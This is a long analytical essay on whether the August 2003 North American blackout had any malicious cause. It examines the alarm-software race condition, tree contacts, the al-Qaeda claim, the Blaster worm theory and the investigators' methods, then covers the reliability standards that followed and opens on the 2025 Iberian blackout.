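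The events after lunch also look like ordinary confusion. At 15:08 the MISO engineer concluded from experience that the Stuart–Atlanta line must be down, removed it from the model and got a valid solution. The engineer then told the control room, where the operators checked their outage schedule, found the line listed as available and said to put it back. The next run failed. The engineer asked for a call to PJM and only then learned that the line had tripped at 14:02. By then, MISO had gone about twenty minutes without the correct line status because of advice given in good faith.

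None of this proves that the engineer forgot. The times are approximate, and the group heard the story from MISO's representatives. A guilty engineer would have told them the same thing. But sabotage seems less likely than forgetfulness, because a saboteur at MISO would also have needed the line in southwestern Ohio to fail, FirstEnergy's alarms to stop, and trees to be touching lines near Cleveland.

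MISO and FirstEnergy coincidentally lost important tools within an hour of each other. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), a set of slides on the interim report, calls MISO's software problem unrelated to FirstEnergy's. The timeline supports this, since each failure had its own history and neither depended on the other.

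### Why the alarms stopped

FirstEnergy's alarm failure is a harder case, because no human action explains it. The alarm program began to malfunction at 14:14. The server running it failed at 14:41 and handed over to a backup, which failed at 14:54. That order suggests the trouble began in the program, not the server. A power cut can be ruled out as the cause, because the company's control facility lost grid power and switched to its emergency supply at 15:41, almost an hour and a half after the alarms had stopped.

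Small errors in such a timeline can change how events seem to be connected. IT World Canada's summary of the interim report put the start of the alarm failure at 2:40 p.m., one minute before the server failed. That timing would make the two failures look like a single breakdown, perhaps of the hardware. The Task Force's slides and the final report both put the start of the alarm failure at about 2:14 p.m.

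The group concluded that the alarm failure was a software failure with no link to malicious activity. After the interim report, it consulted the vendor, which confirmed that it had told the industry how to deal with the problem. If a vendor can describe a fault and tell other customers how to avoid it, the fault is probably in the product. This evidence is good but incomplete, because an attacker can also trigger an existing fault. The group's evidence against this was its interviews and the absence of any reported break-in or intelligence about an attack.

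### Who checked the power lines

On physical sabotage, the security group stated that the few instances of damage to power lines had natural causes, and that nobody had reported suspicious activity near the lines or power plants involved. The group had not examined the lines itself and relied largely on evidence from the electric group's field visits to the three places where FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines had failed.

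A saboteur could short-circuit a line by felling a tree onto it, and the relay recordings might look much like those from a tree that had grown too tall. The field team's findings are useful because they show how long the danger had been there. At Hanna–Juniper, besides the witness, a photograph from the day of the blackout shows the tree still standing, and at least twenty other trees stood in the strip FirstEnergy was supposed to keep clear. At Star–South Canton, the team found the stump of a tree that had been growing in the middle of the strip for fourteen years. That line had also tripped and come back into service three times that afternoon, starting at 14:27, before it failed for good. The investigators explained that each contact burned back the branches, which kept the line working a little longer. A tree falling across a line would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

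According to the slides, the contacts "were not accidents or coincidences". The charge was against FirstEnergy's tree-trimming, though out of context it sounds like an accusation of sabotage.

The missing pieces of tree at Harding–Chamberlin and Star–South Canton weaken this evidence a little. Clearance crews probably removed them, but a police investigator would have wanted the sites left undisturbed. Still, a saboteur would have had to choose three places where a tree was about to touch the line anyway.

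### The al-Qaeda claim

On 18 August the Arabic newspaper *Al-Hayat* published extracts from a communiqué, taken from an Islamist website, that claimed responsibility for the blackout in the name of the Abu Hafs al-Masri Brigades. It said the Brigades had hit two main power plants supplying the eastern United States and major cities in the United States and Canada. They had done so on Osama bin Laden's orders, it said, to damage the American economy and as a present to the people of Iraq.

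*Al Qaida claims responsibility for blackout* (Copley, 2003), a message to a computer security mailing list, reproduced a longer English version of the claim. In it, the Brigades refused to reveal their method because they would probably have to use it again. They said the operation had cost seven thousand dollars and the United States had lost at least ten billion. They also mocked American and Canadian officials for supposedly saying that lightning had destroyed the two plants.

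That last passage counts against the claim. Officials had mentioned lightning in the first hours, but the investigators' eventual account included neither lightning nor the destruction of any power plant. The Brigades may well have taken the detail about the plants from early news reports. They gave no names, times or methods, so the communiqué contained nothing that only the attackers could have known.

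The physical evidence contradicts it more directly. Most of the power plants shut down only at the end of the cascade, about an hour after the first lines failed in Ohio. According to the Task Force's slides, none of them suffered significant damage. The Eastlake unit did shut down earlier, but the investigators found that this did not start the blackout. The intelligence analysts also found no sign of deliberate damage to plants or lines.

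In late July 2003 the two governments had warned the energy industry that al-Qaeda might attack oil facilities, power plants or nuclear plants on the US east coast that summer, which gave the claim some support. But the warning concerned explosions, and there were none before, during or just after the outage. The analysts also found no intelligence report, from before or after the blackout, of a specific plan against the energy system.

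The Brigades also had a poor record. They had claimed to have shot down an aircraft in Kenya in July with a shoulder-fired missile, but according to news accounts cited in Fighel and Marzouk's *Al-Qaida on the Internet*, the aircraft flew into Mount Kenya. UPI's *Al-Qaida says it did Baghdad U.N. bombing* (2003) reports that a week after the blackout claim, a letter with the same signature took credit for the attack on the United Nations headquarters in Baghdad. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Abu Hafs Al-masri Brigades*, little was known about the group beyond its name. Some analysts thought it existed only as internet propaganda, while others were more willing to believe its claims.

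The security group also recorded two later items. An Iranian newspaper published a commentary on computers as a weapon against infrastructure, and a participant in a jihadist chat room wrote that al-Qaeda members had used the blackout as cover to enter the United States from Canada. Neither writer described how anyone could have caused the outage.

### The FBI's testimony

The FBI ran its own inquiry alongside the Task Force's. On the day of the blackout, according to OODA Loop (2003), its counterterrorism office held a conference call with the heads of the eight field offices in the affected area, and local counterterrorism teams worked with the power industry. Larry Mefford, the head of that office, told Congress on 4 September in his prepared testimony, *FBI Infrastructure Awareness* (Mefford, 2003), that the bureau had so far found no evidence of terrorism or other crime, and no indication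 of a computer intrusion, worm or virus. He called the Brigades' claim "no more than wishful thinking" and said that the FBI had no information confirming that the group existed.

The Task Force quoted this testimony in its final report, seven months later. It did not quote a sentence that Mefford added when speaking to the committee, which is in the hearing record but not in the prepared text: "This is a preliminary assessment only, and our investigative efforts continue today." According to the prepared text, the FBI was still working with the homeland security department and the industry to preserve and analyse the power companies' computer logs. The Task Force was thus citing a view the FBI had formed within three weeks, before the security group had interviewed FirstEnergy's operators.

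The FBI's inquiry was also not really independent of the security group's. Swink had listed the FBI among the group's member agencies, so the two inquiries shared people and probably much of their information. But the FBI had wider knowledge of terrorist groups. OODA Loop quotes Mefford as saying that the bureau had seen no evidence of sophisticated computer capability in al-Qaeda, and that investigators had found only very basic skills among terrorists around the world.

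This makes it unlikely that al-Qaeda attacked FirstEnergy's computers, but it has little bearing on other suspects, such as a foreign government, a skilled criminal or a disgruntled employee. The security group reported that, according to assessments at the time, some terrorists and other malicious actors were capable of a computer attack that could disrupt the energy system.

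## How strong was the finding that there was no attack?

The security group found no sign of an attack, but it stated this result in several ways, and some claim more than others. These wordings all appear in the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force:

| Wording | What it commits the writers to |
|---|---|
| "no evidence that malicious actors caused or contributed to the power outage" | The search turned up nothing. How much this means depends on how good the search was. |
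| "sufficient certainty to exclude the probability" of a malicious cyber event | An attack that made a real difference is too unlikely to pursue. |
| An attack "cannot be ruled out entirely" | An attack is still possible. |
| The blackout "was not caused by malicious acts" | There was no attack behind it, without qualification. |

"Exclude the probability" is an odd phrase, since investigators normally exclude a possibility. It could mean merely that an attack was less likely than not, or that the chance of one was close to zero. The group probably meant the second, because it treated the matter as settled and stopped collecting data. It had no evidence of any malicious contribution, but it excluded only an event that directly caused the outage or significantly contributed to it.

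The remark that an attack "cannot be ruled out entirely" is more naturally read as saying that the working group had not completely ruled out an attack on 14 August, because the rest of the sentence is about that day. It could also be about attacks in general, since the sentence before it is about terrorists and others with the skill to disrupt the energy system. The flat denial comes from the Task Force's chapter of recommendations, where it leads up to a call for better security, and no new evidence supports it.

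The group therefore considered an attack on the companies it had looked at very unlikely but not impossible. The public mostly heard an unqualified denial. iTnews' *Malware not a factor in Aug. 14 blackout* opened by reporting that malware did not cause or contribute to the outage, and gave the "no evidence" wording only further down. Officials had been just as definite within an hour of the blackout, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Blackout and the Question of Homeland Security* (2003) criticised their haste that same week.

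### What the interim report promised

In November 2003 the group had been more tentative. Krebs quotes the interim report as finding no evidence of malicious actors in the "analysis to date". On worms and viruses, Schneier (2003), in *Internet Worms and Critical Infrastructure*, quotes a passage in which the group had no indication of a significant effect on power generation and delivery. The passage ends with a promise: "Further SWG analysis will test this finding." (SWG is the Security Working Group.)

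Computer security specialists noticed the hedging. Shively (2003), in *DOE Releases Interim Report on Blackouts/Power Outages, Focus on Cyber Security*, complained that the investigators denied malice in one paragraph and called their inquiries inconclusive in the next. Hamilton (2003) replied on the same mailing list that the interim report was the first of two. Hamilton had talked to people who had not completely ruled out malice but did not think the blackout required it.

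Over the next five months the group reviewed its earlier interviews, consulted people in the power industry and asked General Electric (GE) about its alarm software. It decided that it did not need to collect more data. The final report is not quite clear about whether the group held new interviews. One passage mentions only new analysis of interviews held before November. Another refers to interviews conducted afterwards, but says in the same sentence that the group collected no additional data.

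The group literally kept its promise, because it had promised more analysis, not more evidence. But rereading old interviews is a weak test, because the only mistake it can reveal is that the investigators misunderstood an answer.

### The argument in steps

The group did not set out its reasoning formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Accidents and mistakes explain everything that happened.
2. Intelligence agencies and police knew of no plot.
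3. The companies' staff reported no intrusion.
4. Therefore, no attack caused the blackout or contributed significantly to it.

Even if all three premises are true, they can only make it probable that there was no attack, because all three could also be true if an attack had been hidden. The premises are not equally strong.

The innocent explanation is the best of the three. A hacker could not have caused the tree growth under FirstEnergy's lines, and the electric group had physical evidence that the trees touched the lines. The main thing a hacker could have caused in Ohio was the failure of FirstEnergy's alarms, so the case for an attack depends largely on why the alarms failed.

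The published explanation for how the systems failed without an attack had gaps, though none of them suggests a hacker in particular. Some of FirstEnergy's remote terminals, which let staff at substations see the control system, stopped working between 14:20 and 14:25. FirstEnergy believed that a backlog of data had overloaded them. The investigators never determined why some terminals failed and others did not, and telephone transcripts indicated that the data links to those sites were also down.

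The lack of intelligence pointing to an attack is good evidence against a large terrorist operation, which needs people, money and communications that an agency might detect. It is weak evidence against sabotage by a single employee with a grudge. The group also relied on the absence of incident reports, although it had found that power companies reported security incidents unevenly, whether to their own security staff, the police or the government. Some companies doubted that governments could protect such information from disclosure under freedom-of-information laws. If companies often fail to report incidents, investigators would expect a lack of reports whether or not there had been an attack.

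### Seven organisations and the unread logs

The interviews covered only seven organisations, including GE, so the sweeping statement about malicious acts goes further than the evidence the group had collected.

The group's own recommendations give reasons to doubt what the interviews could reveal. Recommendation 37 calls for better forensic skills because the group had found that, at some companies, the staff responsible for the energy management system lacked the tools, documentation and training to carry out forensic or diagnostic work on it. Some organisations were excellent at this, but overall performance was lacking. Recommendation 35 reports that some companies monitored their networks too poorly to detect failures, including those caused by malicious code.

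The group does not name the companies, so FirstEnergy may or may not have been among them.

Other findings concern the possibility of an insider attack. At some companies, people with no need to be there could get near sensitive computers and were not always escorted as strictly as the rules required. Some contractors had less thorough background checks than regular employees. At one company, poor maintenance contracts created a risk that operators could change parts of the energy management system without the vendor knowing.

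Logs could have filled some of these gaps, but the group decided that it did not need to analyse data from routers, firewalls, intrusion detection systems or energy management systems. Router and firewall logs can show which outside machines connected to a network and when. Intrusion detection systems record traffic that resembles a known attack. The group also chose not to review what it called physical security materials, or change management logs, which record changes to software and would have been useful in looking for an insider.

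The group did not need to read the logs of every company involved, which would have taken a long time. The main doubt was about one company's alarms, so a few days of FirstEnergy's logs would have covered most of it, and the group had specialists from Carnegie Mellon's computer security centre who could have read them. The decision is still partly defensible, because a skilled intruder can erase logs, and companies that could not examine their own systems may not have kept good ones. The FBI was also working on the companies' logs in September, so somebody may have checked, but the security chapter gives no result from that work.

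Interviews are much better evidence that an attack took place than that none did. After the 2015 power cut in Ukraine, the US Department of Homeland Security concluded that hackers had remotely switched circuit breakers. According to International Business Times, the department based this on interviews with six Ukrainian organisations and could not independently review the technical evidence. Some security researchers criticised the analysis. Even so, six organisations describing an attack is good evidence that one happened, while seven organisations that noticed nothing may have missed one.

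### When is finding nothing strong evidence?

A small calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the search. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the investigation. Let p be the chance, before anyone investigates, that a hacker stopped FirstEnergy's alarms. Let d be the chance that the search would find the hacker if there was one. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new chance of a hacker as

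p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 5% and the search would catch nine hackers out of ten (d = 90%), finding nothing cuts the chance of an attack from 5% to about 0.5%. If the search would catch only two out of ten (d = 20%), the chance falls only to about 4%. Investigators could truthfully write "we found no evidence" in both cases.

The value of d also depends on what the investigators are looking for. A worm that crashes computers is hard to miss, and the staff who clean it off will remember it. Investigators can easily overlook a patient intruder who leaves everything running, so the interviews were probably closer to the 20% search in that case.

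By the same rough arithmetic, if the interviews had left a 4% chance of an attack, and checking the logs would have caught 80% of the hackers the interviews missed, a clean result would have lowered that chance to about 0.8%. That would have been a large improvement for fairly little work.

### The defect in the alarm software

The best evidence against an attack on the alarms came from engineers outside the security group. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how about half a dozen people at GE Energy worked with FirstEnergy and the consulting firm KEMA to find out why the alarms had stopped. FirstEnergy used GE's XA/21 system, which had about four million lines of code, roughly a million of them in the alarm program.

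At first nobody knew whether the cause was a software problem or something else, as some people had speculated. The engineers went through the code and tried to reproduce the failure in GE's laboratory in Florida. They eventually succeeded by feeding alarms into the program while inserting delays. They identified the fault in early October, about eight weeks after the blackout.

The fault was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of two processes. Normally, when two parts of a program need to change the same data, one waits for the other to finish. In the XA/21, a coding error allowed both to write to the same data structure at once, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds, and GE said that the software had run for more than three million hours at its customers' sites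 without the error occurring.

The alarm program failed without warning because it was still running, stuck in a loop. It never finished processing one alarm, so it never reached the next. New data piled up and overflowed its buffers. The Task Force attributed the main server's failure to the stalled program, the backlog of data going to the remote terminals, or both. The backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state and soon failed too.

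At 15:08 FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server with a "warm" reboot. Their diagnostics showed everything running, but the alarms stayed frozen. The company didn't learn until late that evening, on a call with GE, that it would have had to shut down and restart the entire system.

The system's history also makes an ordinary fault more plausible. It had been in service since 1995, and its last major update was in 1998. Its alarm program had failed before, although FirstEnergy said it had never failed in this way. The company had already decided to replace the system.

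A reproduced defect is much stronger evidence against a hack than an interview in which nobody remembers a hacker. To continue the illustration, suppose the engineers had a 50% chance of finding a defect that produced these symptoms if no hacker was involved, and a 2% chance of finding one by coincidence if a hacker was responsible. Finding one then divides the odds of a hacker by 25, and the 4% probability left after weak interviews falls to about 0.2%.

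The engineers had a stake in the outcome. FirstEnergy stood to gain if the fault lay in a supplier's product, but for GE, the supplier, a worm would have been a less embarrassing explanation. GE's acceptance of the blame is therefore stronger evidence than FirstEnergy's account alone.

The experiment showed only that the defect could stop the alarms in this way. The engineers inferred from this that it had done so on 14 August. An attacker could in principle have triggered the defect on purpose, but that is very hard to believe. The attacker would have needed to know about an error that GE itself had not found and to hit a window of milliseconds, on an afternoon when overgrown trees were about to take out three major lines.

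The public learned of the defect slowly. Techdirt's *Northeast Blackout Caused By A Software Bug* (2004), posted on 11 February, described it as newly discovered, about four months after the engineers had found it. By then GE had sent a patch to more than 100 utilities. The security chapter of the final report mentions that the group consulted the vendor about the remedy, but does not describe the laboratory work, which would have been the strongest evidence for the chapter's conclusion.

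### The Blaster worm

In those four months, the most persistent alternative explanation was Blaster, a worm that spread among computers running Microsoft Windows. It appeared on 11 August, three days before the blackout, and infected more than a million machines. The load it put on a computer was often enough to crash the machine, even without any deliberate damage.

In December 2003, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the successive failures of FirstEnergy's alarm program, remote consoles and servers looked like a worm moving through a network while technicians tried to remove it. He also noticed that the interim report ruled out worm damage to "the power generation and delivery systems" and asked why it did not mention the alarm systems. In a second essay, *Blaster and the Great Blackout* (2003), he accepted that the computers controlling generation and delivery were insulated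 from the internet, but still thought, without claiming proof, that the alarm failures looked like the work of a worm.

A ZDNet column reposted by Capitalism Magazine went further. It described FirstEnergy's failed computers as Windows machines and cited the antivirus researcher Mikko Hypponen, who thought that Blaster had not caused the blackout but that the blackout would not have happened without the worm.

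The suspicion had some basis. In January 2003 another worm, Slammer, had disabled monitoring computers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which was shut down at the time. NERC later concluded that Slammer had caused no outages but had blocked commands used to operate other utilities.

The government's answer was a study for the National Communications System, an office of the US homeland security department, which modelled internet traffic and looked for a correlation between Blaster and the blackout. According to the security group, the study supported the finding that worms and viruses had no significant impact on power generation and delivery. The final report gives no figures from the study and hardly describes its method, so outsiders could not judge it. A study of this kind could show whether the worm had disturbed the internet around the power companies, but it would probably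 not reveal one infected computer on a private network, which is what Schneier suspected.

The facts about FirstEnergy's system are a better answer. Schneier had asked which operating system the alarm computers used. The XA/21 did not run on Windows, so Blaster could not have infected it, and most of his argument fails. The race condition explains the rest of the sequence. The backup server inherited the same stalled program and failed soon after the main one, so a worm is not needed to explain the second failure.

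Before the defect became public, Cooper (2003), who edited a mailing list on Windows security, had suggested that the remote terminals described in the interim report might have stalled without an attack, simply because the main system could no longer accept their data. In interviews soon after the blackout, FirstEnergy's computer staff described restarting servers and discussing a full reboot. If they had spent the afternoon removing a worm, they would have had to hide it from the investigators.

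The choice of operating system does not rule out a milder claim. In *Blaster worm linked to severity of blackout* (2003), Gary Seifert of the energy department's laboratory in Idaho said that Blaster had not affected the control systems internally but had delayed the data that utilities received from one another over public networks. This may have happened, but FirstEnergy's system kept sending accurate data to MISO and AEP after its alarms failed, and once the cascade was under way, it moved too fast for operators to stop it even with perfect data. Slow links could have made the hour before the cascade more confusing, though the final report does not really settle by how much.

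The stronger version of the story persisted despite the evidence against it. Eight years after the blackout, Scientific American's *Expert: A Virus Caused the Blackout of 2003* still presented it as fact that a computer virus had accidentally cut off power to the entire Northeast.

### The claim about Chinese hackers

In May 2008 the magazine *National Journal* reported that hackers had got into American power plants and had possibly triggered the 2003 blackout and a later one in Florida. The blog post *The Chinese Turned Out My Lights Maybe* (emptywheel, 2008) quotes the main passages. Tim Bennett, one of the magazine's sources and a former president of a trade group for computer security companies, believed that China's People's Liberation Army had played a role in the outages. He said US intelligence officials had told him that the army gained access in 2003 to a network that controlled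 electric power.

A month later, Poulsen (2008) reported in *Former White House Advisor* that Paul Kurtz, a security consultant who had worked at the White House at the time of the blackout, disputed the story. Poulsen also pointed out that the evidence was indirect, since the magazine relied on two security professionals who were repeating what unnamed officials had said. Poulsen was open to such ideas, and according to the ZDNet column, he had been the first to suggest a link between Blaster and the blackout.

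Kurtz's denial is not strong evidence by itself, because a former official can be wrong or may not have been told. The technical findings are a better reason to reject the claim that Chinese hackers caused the blackout. The published passages include no specific effect of hacking that the trees and the race condition do not already explain.

The evidence against Bennett's statement about access is weaker. Hackers could have entered a power company's network in 2003, looked around and left without affecting the grid. The defect in the alarm software and the burnt trees do not show whether this happened. Only the interviews and the intelligence reports count against it, and neither would be likely to reveal a careful foreign intruder. Router and firewall logs might have done so, but the security group did not need them to answer its question, whether an attack had helped to cause the blackout.

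## What became of the recommendations, including a standing plan for future investigations?

The security group found no attack on 14 August, but its interviews revealed weaknesses that an attacker could use, so it wrote 15 of the proposals in the final report. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force merged two of them with the electric group's proposals on operator training (Recommendation 19) and real-time tools (Recommendation 22). The other 13 became Recommendations 32 to 44 of the report's 46.

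### What the security group wanted changed

Recommendation 32 had the largest effect. Under it, NERC's security standards would be among the reliability standards that the Task Force wanted lawmakers to make mandatory. NERC already had a temporary security standard, Urgent Action Standard 1200, issued on 13 August 2003, the day before the blackout. The group wanted NERC to write a permanent version, explain to companies how to comply and check that they did.

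Some of the proposals would have helped FirstEnergy even if no hacker was involved. Recommendation 35 asked companies to monitor the health of their computer systems and make sure computer staff told grid operators about faults, which FirstEnergy's staff had not done. Recommendation 33 asked companies to have proper procedures for testing and installing software, and vendors to supply fixes promptly. Recommendation 38 called for regular risk assessments, because some control areas had treated the energy management system as a "black box" and left it off the list of systems to assess.

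Other proposals dealt more directly with intruders. Many companies banned wireless access to their networks but never checked whether staff obeyed, so Recommendation 39 asked for periodic reviews and better detection. Recommendations 40 and 41 covered access to sensitive equipment and background checks on contractors. Recommendation 44 concerned what an outsider could learn from company websites and trade publications, or by drawing out employees in conversation, although the group had no evidence that anyone had done this before the blackout. Two more were about management: Recommendation 34 asked for a written security strategy, and Recommendation 43 for a security chief with real authority, since at several companies the security staff answered to the head of information technology. (Recommendation 37, on forensic skills, came from the weaknesses that made the group's interviews less reliable.)

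Recommendation 42 made NERC's information sharing centre the main place for power companies to report security incidents. By 2006 a NERC standard required companies to report sabotage. If companies follow it, an absence of incident reports is better evidence that there was no attack than it was in 2003.

Recommendation 36 asked the two governments to study the weak points of their shared grid. In January 2004, a joint team had begun a pilot study that included the power lines and dams at Niagara Falls. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) says that the officials carrying out the recommendation later decided to look instead for the points whose loss would do the most damage to the grid, regardless of their distance from the border. The blackout supports this approach, since the lines that started it were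 around Cleveland and Akron.

### How the standards became law in the United States

A year after the blackout, compliance was still voluntary. *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later* (2004), a progress report by Natural Resources Canada and the U.S. Department of Energy, listed a reliability law as a major challenge still ahead. NERC had extended its temporary security standard by a year, to August 2005. In October 2003, NERC and the US homeland security department had also started a project to detect threats to the industry in general by identifying threatening activity in computer logs. The progress report gives no findings from that project about 14 August.

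Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which President Bush signed on 8 August. Under the Act, FERC certifies a single "electric reliability organization" to write and enforce standards for the American part of the grid. FERC can approve a proposed standard or send it back, and everyone who owns, operates or uses the high-voltage grid must comply with approved standards. NERC was the only applicant, and FERC certified it in 2006. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed, in its order *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System*.

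The cyber security standards took longer. NERC's board accepted eight of them, numbered CIP-002 to CIP-009 (for "critical infrastructure protection"), in May 2006. They replaced the temporary standard on 1 June, but NERC had not sent them to FERC by the end of that month. FERC approved them in January 2008, almost four years after the Task Force's final report. The standards required companies to identify their critical computer systems, control access to them, screen employees, assess risks regularly and make someone accountable for security.

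Most of the security group's proposals ended up in one set of standards. The 2006 implementation report divided Recommendations 32 to 44 into 14 items and counted three as complete. The other 11 were pending regulators' approval of the standards.

The security group's contribution was to argue that security belonged among the mandatory rules and to give examples of what went wrong when it was optional. The group deserves little credit for the law itself, because the provisions were already in bills before Congress when the final report appeared, and NERC had been asking for them. NERC was also already writing a permanent security standard.

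Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies complied in the voluntary period. NERC asked for full compliance with the temporary standard by 1 January 2005 and then checked for it, but shared the detailed results only with a committee of its board, in confidence.

### How Canada gave the rules force

In Canada the provinces regulate most of the grid, so no single law could do what the American Act did. The federal government has authority over electricity exports, international power lines and a category of interprovincial lines that still had no lines in it in 2015. Each province had to find its own legal route. The table shows the position that year, as reported in the Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference's *After the Blackout* (2015).

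| Jurisdiction | What gives NERC's standards force |
|---|---|
| Ontario | Electricity market rules, since 2002; fines of up to C$1 million per breach |
| Alberta | A regulation and a ministerial order, both from 2007; fines of up to C$1 million a day |
| British Columbia | The Utilities Commission Act; fines of up to C$1 million a day in extreme cases |
| Quebec | The energy regulator adopts standards with advice from NERC under a 2009 agreement; fines of up to C$500,000 a day |
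| Manitoba | Two regulations from 2012, on the standards and on penalties |
| Saskatchewan | A 2009 memorandum between NERC, its regional body and the provincial utility, SaskPower |
| New Brunswick | The Electricity Act and a 2013 regulation |
| Nova Scotia | A 2006 memorandum between NERC and the provincial utility regulator |
| Prince Edward Island | No agreement with NERC; contracts with New Brunswick's utility impose some of the requirements |
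| Newfoundland and Labrador | No formal adoption; the provincial utility follows similar guidelines |
| International power lines | A 2006 memorandum with the National Energy Board and a 2012 order |

The three northern territories have grids of their own that do not connect to the continental one.

Ontario had mandatory standards before the blackout, earlier than anywhere else in North America. Quebec was much slower. Its regulator had adopted 43 standards by early 2015 and had set 12 of them to take effect that April. The ministers' paper names SaskPower itself as the regulatory authority in Saskatchewan, so the company that must follow the rules also oversees them.

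The ministers concluded that mandatory standards had largely dealt with the causes of the 2003 blackout, and they cited the fact that no blackout on that scale had occurred since. This is weak evidence, because such blackouts are so rare that twelve years might have passed without one even under the old rules. Better evidence is that regulators can now penalise a company for the kinds of failings the Task Force found at FirstEnergy.

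### The plan for the next investigation

Recommendation 14 was about how to investigate. The Task Force wanted the governments of the United States, Canada and Mexico, in consultation with NERC, to agree on a standing framework for inquiries into future blackouts. The agreement would do six things:

- set criteria for when to open an investigation;
- say who would sit on the task force guiding it, which should be international if the event had international consequences;
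- provide for coordination with states, provinces, NERC and others;
- name the agencies that would order companies to preserve records, set deadlines for sending data to a central store, and arrange interviews with control-room staff;
- give guidance on keeping data confidential;
- list the kinds of expertise that the investigators would probably need.

Members of the electric group suggested the standing plan. They had noticed that NASA made a similar plan after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, and used it immediately when it lost *Columbia* in 2003. The blackout investigators had no such plan, and some of the physical evidence was gone before they reached it.

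NASA had an easier task, since one agency can write a plan and order its own staff to follow it. Three governments would have needed to agree on whose officials could give orders to whose companies. Naming an agency in an agreement would also not have created the compulsory powers that the Task Force lacked in Canada. The six points also leave out the security group's question of how engineers should work with police and intelligence agencies, and who decides that an attack is unlikely enough to stop looking for evidence of one.

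On the technical side, the Task Force used Recommendation 11 to ask FERC and the Canadian authorities to require power companies to collect and report the data that investigators would need after a blackout. In 2003 some of that data did not exist, and some came in incompatible formats. In Recommendation 28, the Task Force added that recorders should take their time from GPS, which would have spared the investigators much of their work on unsynchronised clocks.

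### What the governments did about it

The 2004 progress report describes actions under ten headings but mentions neither Recommendation 11 nor Recommendation 14. Two years later, the three governments still had no agreement, but Natural Resources Canada had drafted an emergency plan for energy shortages and major power failures, which it thought could serve as a basis for cooperation in an inquiry. The US energy department had also reviewed the 2003 investigation to work out what data and early decisions a future one would need.

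NERC had done the most. Its board had approved a plan for companies to record certain grid data routinely, with synchronised clocks, and keep it for a minimum period. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force compared this to the black box on an airliner. Two standards to implement the plan were close to a vote in June 2006. Such recorders would help an electric group more than a security group, because they capture what happened on the power lines, not who logged in to control-room computers.

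In May 2005 NERC's board also approved a procedure for investigating blackouts. The Task Force expected NERC to handle most cases under this procedure and tell the governments what it found. In the rare case that called for more, the president, the prime minister or both would decide whether governments should take part. The 2003 inquiry began in roughly the same way. Recommendation 14 had asked for criteria in advance, but the governments did not set any.

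The roles had changed considerably by July 2014, when a version of the procedure titled *Blackout and Disturbance Response Procedures* took effect (NERC, 2014). Under it, NERC's chief executive decides whether an event needs an analysis at NERC level, and one of NERC's directors leads that analysis. If governments want their own inquiry, even a multinational one, they should take "primarily an oversight and support role". The help NERC might want from them includes the authority to make companies report data. Team members sign a standard confidentiality agreement whose main duties last five years, and they may release information about the event only through NERC's official reports, much as in 2003.

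The procedure gives more weight to the possibility of an attack than Recommendation 14 did. NERC must judge early on whether a physical or cyber attack may be involved, and notify government agencies at once if it suspects one. According to the procedure, this matters because operators would have to restore power differently if an attacker might still be active. If NERC and the agencies want a criminal analysis, NERC formally tells the affected companies to keep all relevant information. The final analysis must "either identify or rule out" a deliberate attack.

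That is a higher standard than the security group met in 2003, when it wrote that an attack could not be ruled out entirely. But NERC says little about how to meet it. Its guidelines describe the work of 13 teams, on subjects from tree-trimming to generators, but not the work of a security team. A list of typical teams elsewhere includes one, marked "if needed". In 2006 NERC was working with the energy department on a separate framework for investigations with security implications, to cover police work, sensitive information and intelligence. That framework may fill the gap if they finished it, though the 2014 procedure does not refer to it.

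Giving NERC the lead also raises again the objection that investigators would be judging themselves, because one of the 13 teams assesses whether NERC's own standards were adequate. NERC is more independent of the power companies than it was in 2003, but it is now legally responsible for the standards that team would examine.

### The outage of 8 September 2011

The first serious test involving Mexico came on 8 September 2011, when a technician's switching error near Yuma, Arizona, led to the loss of a major power line. Within eleven minutes, about 2.7 million customers in Southern California, Arizona and Baja California had no electricity, more than a million of them in Mexico.

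Under Recommendation 14, this event should have had an international task force because its consequences were international. Instead, FERC and NERC opened a joint inquiry the next day, and their staff published the findings in spring 2012. Mexico did not share the lead, though the inquiry covered CFE, the Mexican state electricity company that ran the Baja California grid, as one of the affected organisations.

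This probably did little harm to the finding on the cause, since the trouble began in Arizona, where FERC had legal authority. The 2003 investigators had been similarly lucky that the first lines failed in Ohio. If the first failure had been in Baja California, FERC would have had to rely on Mexican cooperation without the kind of agreement the Task Force had proposed seven years earlier.

A year after the outage, FERC and the Canadian governments' electricity working group endorsed principles for sharing data in cross-border investigations. FERC and the FPT Group's *Principles for Data Sharing* (2012) states that it does not legally bind any government, and Mexico was not a party to it. By 2015 the two sides and NERC had also drafted a protocol for sharing confidential data after a cross-border disturbance, which each jurisdiction could adapt. By then, Mexican authorities had joined the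 American and Canadian officials' oversight group on grid reliability.

Canada's federal regulator has since made a narrower arrangement with the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, the regional body for the northeastern United States and eastern Canada. Their memorandum, published by the Canada Energy Regulator, provides for help with inquiries and joint technical working groups "when possible", and for information sharing within legal limits.

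## How was the same question handled after the Iberian blackout of 2025?

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. According to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, the blackout affected around 60 million people, more than in 2003. Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

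Voltage in Spain was too high, rather than too low as it had been in Ohio. Lines that carry little power produce reactive power, which raises voltage, and power plants are supposed to absorb the surplus. Shortly after noon, power on the grid began to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations, but their measures, such as cutting exports to France, also raised voltage. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they could not respond when voltage rose.

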